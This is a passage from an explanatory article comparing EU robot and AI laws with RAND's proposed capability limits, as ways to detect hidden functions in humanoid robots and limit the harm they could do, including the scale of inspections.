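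| Law | Date | Hidden functions | Changes after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Covered only where they affect safety | The robot must keep records of changes to its safety software |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Unauthorised access and needless data collection break the rules | Security updates, normally for at least five years |
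| AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No specific search for triggers | A new assessment after a substantial modification |

The Machinery Regulation requires a robot to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to record any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. The maker must be able to show which versions of the safety software it has installed over the previous five years. These records would help an auditor find out when a robot's behaviour changed. But because they concern safety, they might not include a program that secretly sends out video.

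The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to dealing with a hidden function. It requires makers to protect products against unauthorised access and to process only the data that the product needs. Since September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. A robot like the Go1, with its undocumented remote access, would probably break the main rules if a company first supplied it in the EU after 11 December 2027. The date applies to each individual robot, so new units of an older model must comply too. Robots supplied before then are exempt from most of those duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

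An amending law delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, moving some from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028. Whether the rules apply depends on what a robot does, which is awkward for a machine whose job can change every week. A humanoid that carries towels may not be covered, but it could be if a police force used it to assess suspects.

All three laws rely heavily on the maker's own assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers of most connected products declare for themselves that they have met its requirements, without using an outside laboratory. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess a machine when a self-evolving, machine-learning system performs a safety function. A humanoid with a conventional safety controller might avoid this assessment even if a vision-language-action model directs everything else it does.

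A dishonest maker could sign a false declaration. The declaration still has some value, because an auditor who later finds the hidden function doesn't have to prove that the maker meant to spy. Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That may deter a company that hopes to keep selling in Europe, but probably not a state that plans to use the function only once.

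### RAND's limits on capability

Vermeer and colleagues propose limiting the harm a robot could do if the audit missed something. Their general principle, least functionality, is that a maker should include only the hardware and software a robot needs for its task, and should have to justify anything more. A robot that only inspects shelves would have no hands, and a cleaning robot would have no microphone.

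Leaving out hardware that a robot doesn't need works well for a robot with one job, because an inspector can confirm that a microphone is missing more reliably than that it is harmless. But this principle conflicts with the reason for buying a general-purpose robot. If a hotel wants one machine to clean rooms, carry bags and greet guests, it can justify almost every sensor and joint. A buyer can still apply the principle more narrowly, for example by ordering a humanoid without a cellular modem.

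Vermeer and colleagues also suggest limits on speed, range of motion and torque. Lowering the top speed of Unitree's G1 from 2 metres a second to 1 would cut its kinetic energy from 70 joules to 17.5, but would hardly change the roughly 190 joules it releases when it falls over. The speed limit has to come from a weaker motor or a separate safety controller, because someone who hijacks the main computer could remove a limit stored there.

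They also propose banning artificial general intelligence from robot controllers and allowing only narrow AI that specialises in navigation and the robot's task. This ban is harder to enforce because researchers disagree about what counts as general intelligence, and inspectors have no simple way to measure it. The line between narrow and general AI is already hard to draw, because general AI models such as GPT-6 Astra can control robot arms in tests.

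An inspector couldn't tell the two kinds of AI apart by measuring onboard memory instead. When compressed, the general language model Qwen3.8-27B takes up about as much memory as an uncompressed copy of OpenVLA, which only produces robot movements. A limit low enough to keep out the language model would also keep out the robot model, unless the robot model's developers compressed it. A general model in the cloud could control even a robot with very little memory, so the ban would also need to limit connections.

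Bans on combinations of capabilities are easier to defend in extreme cases. Vermeer and colleagues would forbid civilian sales of armed, generally capable robots with artificial general intelligence, and would keep even simple robots out of military command centres. Guards can enforce the command-centre ban at the door without knowing how a robot's software works. A ban on built-in weapons is less effective for a humanoid, which can pick up a knife or a gun.

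Vermeer and colleagues admit that few restrictions come without an economic cost, and banning their worst-case combination of mobility, dexterity and onboard computing everywhere would rule out much of what makes advanced humanoids valuable. They prefer rules that depend on where the robot is used. For example, a capable humanoid could work in a fenced warehouse but not in a refinery. Such a rule requires someone to notice when the owner moves the robot.

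They also warn that a maker could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that inspections may be difficult to scale to the number of robots in use. The second warning is right about inspecting every machine individually. At the 2026 rate, manufacturers ship about 50,000 humanoids a year. If each inspection took one person two days, inspecting them all would take about 450 people working 220 days a year, and most of the robots would need another inspection after the next update.

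Inspecting software releases is much more manageable. If 100 models are on the market, each is updated monthly, and an expert needs ten working days to examine each update, the work would take 12,000 working days a year, or about 55 full-time experts. A large country could afford them, although people with the right skills are scarce. These experts would not notice if someone altered a few robots on their way to one ministry, so that ministry would still have to open some of its own robots.
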